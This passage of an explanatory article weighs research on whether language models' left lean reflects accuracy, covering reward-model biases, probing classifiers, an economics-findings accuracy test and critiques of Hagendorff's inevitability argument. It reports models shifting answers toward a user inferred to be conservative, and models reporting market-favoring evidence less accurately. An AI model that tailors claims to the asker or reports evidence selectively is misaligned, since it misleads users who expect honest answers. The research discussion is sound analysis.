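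The location of the British Museum also gives a model no evidence about labor unions. The lean must have come from the base models or from some pattern in the facts that the checks missed. Fulay and colleagues concede that their models may have learned quirks of the datasets instead of truth. *Identifying Political Bias in AI*, in Communications of the ACM, offers two explanations: no dataset is completely objective, or the models already associated truth with one side's politics.

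The second possibility would fit the claim about web text and the accuracy explanation equally well. Ceron and colleagues counted far more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in Pythia's training corpus. A model could have learned from that text to associate left-leaning statements with reliability, whether or not they are reliable.

Fulay and colleagues also didn't train the same base models to reward something unrelated to truth, such as good grammar. Those models might have leaned left too, so we can't tell from the experiment whether training on truth increased the lean.

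### Later work on truth and reward models

Reward models take on values from their base models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "freedom" and a Gemma-based one to versions of "love", even though the same developer had trained both on the same ratings. The researchers traced the difference to the base models. The difference doesn't correspond neatly to left and right, since the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while the Gemma-based ones ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher.

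The lean in reward models also depends on the test. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with Americans' answers to Pew surveys and found that the models most closely matched less formally educated people from the South. Elle and Fulay's team both tested UltraRM and a model from OpenAssistant. Their results could differ because the models only weakly preferred some survey answers to others, much as random answers could explain why base models matched moderates.

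In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) searched the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B's assistant version for the link between truth and politics that Fulay suspected. They trained simple classifiers to tell from this activity whether a statement was true, using statements from uncontroversial Wikipedia articles. The classifiers were right at least 94 percent of the time on new statements of the same kind.

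The researchers then applied the classifiers to 360 disputed statements on 12 topics, including climate change and election integrity. By default, one classifier gave the statements that liberals tend to endorse a median 86 percent probability of being true. When the researchers instructed the model to respond as a conservative Republican, the same classifier gave those statements a median probability well below 50 percent.

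Some of the liberal statements are true, so an accurate model should rate them highly by default. But the evidence for a statement doesn't depend on which character a model is playing. The classifiers seem to have learned something closer to what the current character would assert, and a reward model trained on facts could have learned the same thing. On some subjects, though, the model's knowledge limited the character's effect. Even when playing a conservative, the model rarely denied that climate change is real.

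Training on accurate text doesn't always move a model to the left. When Graham and colleagues trained a Gemma model on scientifically accurate answers about food safety, its average score on unrelated topics moved slightly to the right, from 0.582 to 0.550 on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The shift was nearly as large as the one after training on right-leaning economics.

If a model's answers reflected only the evidence, they should also be the same for everyone. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models leaned left by default but moved to the right when the person asking was identified as a conservative Republican. The models that leaned furthest left moved the most. Part of the default lean may therefore come from what the models infer about who is asking.

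### Economic questions with published answers

The most direct test of the accuracy explanation uses questions with published answers, some of which favor each side. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, built such a test from 10,490 findings in leading economics and finance journals. Each finding links a cause to an outcome, with the effect classed as an increase, a decrease, mixed or not significant.

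Four language models, which weren't given the result, predicted what supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would each expect. The two sides expect different answers, for example, on whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. The models' majority predictions for the two sides differed on 1,056 findings. Two economics professors reviewed a sample of 126 classifications and accepted 94 and 98 percent of them.

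In 878 of the contested cases, the published result matched one side's expectation. It matched the intervention side in 507 cases and the market side in 371. Lee and colleagues gave 20 models a description of each setting and asked for the direction of the effect. The table shows how often some of them were right:

| Model | Result favors intervention | Result favors the market |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.5% | 58.2% |
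| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% |
| Average of 13 closed models | 72.5% | 64.1% |
| Average of 7 open models | 66.1% | 51.9% |

Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the result favored intervention. The exceptions were Gemini 3 Flash and two Claude models, and newer models tended to have smaller gaps. The gap was widest on health care, at 20 points, and was only 1 point on trade. Comparing questions of similar difficulty reduced the overall gap only from 10.5 to 9.5 points.

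These results count against the idea that models lean left only because they follow the evidence. If that were true, they would follow it just as well when it favored the market, but most of them missed more of the findings that favored the market.

Lee and colleagues also measured the direction of the errors:

error direction = 100 × (errors towards intervention − errors towards the market) / all errors

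The average score was 2.3 for closed models and 7.3 for open ones, and 15 of the 20 models had a positive score. This measure understates the lean because a model can make an error towards the market only when the result favors intervention, and more results favored intervention than the market. A model with no lean that wrongly chose the other side's answer a fifth of the time would make about 101 errors towards the market and 74 towards intervention, so its score would be negative. With equal numbers of cases on each side, 18 of the 20 models had a positive score.

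The accuracy explanation can partly account for errors that favor intervention. If 58 percent of published results favor intervention, a model with no information about a particular result will be right most often by guessing intervention. All its wrong guesses will then point the same way, even if it has no political bias. On average, 59.5 percent of the models' predictions that matched one side favored intervention, only slightly more than the true share, though the models often got individual cases wrong.

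But this defense explains only a mild lean. A model that got every case right would side with intervention 58 percent of the time, which is far less one-sided than GPT-5.5's answers in the Washington Post's test.

The researchers also found a gap between the two sides before post-training in both models they checked. In Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, the gap grew from 11.5 points in the base version to 16.4 in the assistant version. In the smaller Qwen3-8B, it grew from about 10 points to 20.

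### Must a harmless and honest model lean left?

Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart argues more broadly, in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, that harmless and honest models must lean left. Developers try to make models both of these things, as well as helpful. In practice, Hagendorff argues, a harmless model avoids hate speech, harassment and exclusion, and preventing these is a progressive priority. An honest model follows the best evidence, which he says people on the far right are more likely to reject on subjects such as climate change and vaccines. He concludes that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are arguing against alignment.

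The step about harmlessness depends on what counts as harm. Many conservatives regard abortion, drug use and the weakening of families as serious harms, and a model built around those concerns would refuse different requests. Hagendorff acknowledges that a conservative framework might give more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, and that developers' guidelines leave these out. So the lean results from the values developers chose and isn't inevitable.

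Hagendorff's descriptions of left and right also assume much of the conclusion. Hagendorff associates the left with openness, reflective thinking and tolerance of ambiguity, and the right with rigidity and a greater tendency to manipulate others. Hagendorff then compares governments on military spending, emissions, education spending, inequality and health, using ethical theories that prioritize reducing harm and distributing resources fairly. If inequality counts as a harm, a government that redistributes more is less harmful by definition. A comparison based on economic growth, public order or religious freedom could come out differently. Even if liberals are more open to new ideas on average, that doesn't make their position on any particular policy more honest.

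The premise about honesty is sound for some questions, such as whether a model should treat a false claim about vaccines as a reasonable view. It shouldn't. But honesty also requires reporting evidence that favors the market, and most models in Lee and colleagues' study were worse at that. Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues as showing that making models more truthful increases their lean, but Fulay and colleagues' experiment lacked the comparison needed to show that.

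The argument for inevitability also leaves out helpfulness, the third aim. A helpful model would write a good case for school vouchers when asked. Google presumably wants Gemini to be harmless and honest too, yet Gemini gave both sides in nearly all its answers to the Washington Post's questions.

In reply to proposals like this, Hagendorff argues that real neutrality is neither feasible nor desirable, because it would mean indifference to harm. Stray (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, avoids this problem by defining a neutral answer as one that people with opposing views approve of as much as possible, and to a similar degree. Stray tested the idea with 7,434 people, who made 208,152 evaluations of AI answers. The default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, while Grok's did not. This definition suits questions of value better than questions of fact,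 since both sides could approve of a wrong answer.

Hagendorff's argument reduces to the weaker claim that developers' current rules about harm push models to the left. That claim explains the lean by post-training rather than by evidence.

### When informed opinion agrees with you

Byrne Hobart, who traces the lean to who chooses to write, responds to people who think that models lean left because the left is correct. In Capital Gains, he observes that people with access to the newest media of their time have often found that informed opinion agreed with them. Someone who first went online in the late 1990s could read in *Wired* that smart people were vaguely libertarian and optimistic about technology. The sender of the first telegraph message assumed that the recipient believed in God, without specifying which one.

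These examples show that a new medium tends to agree with the people who dominate it whether or not they are right, so that agreement is weak evidence for their views. The examples don't show that today's informed opinion is wrong. The reply is much weaker against findings that people can check independently, such as global warming, which thermometers and ice cores would show whoever wrote about them.

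Hobart also warns that a question's wording can determine how people answer it. Almost everyone would oppose hereditary privileges that give a lucky few exclusive, high-paying jobs or subsidized homes. Some would change their minds if they learned that the question was about membership in a dockworkers' union and rent-controlled apartments. An accuracy test could therefore favor one side through its choice of questions and wording, even if every answer in its key were correct.

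Published research could have a similar problem. Lee and colleagues caution that a set of careful studies can still give a skewed picture, because researchers choose what to study and journals choose what to publish. Most economics professors lean left, which could influence both choices. If it does, the true share of results favoring intervention may be lower than 58 percent, and the lean of a model that matches the literature would partly reflect who wrote it, not just the evidence.

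A skew of that kind wouldn't excuse the models' errors, though. The market-side results they missed were in the journals too.

Researchers could reduce the problem by using registered reports, studies that journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. Economists from both camps could choose the questions together, and models could predict the results before the studies were finished, so they could not have memorized them. The researchers would then compare the models' errors on equal numbers of results favoring each side. A model that was only following the evidence should predict both sets about equally well.
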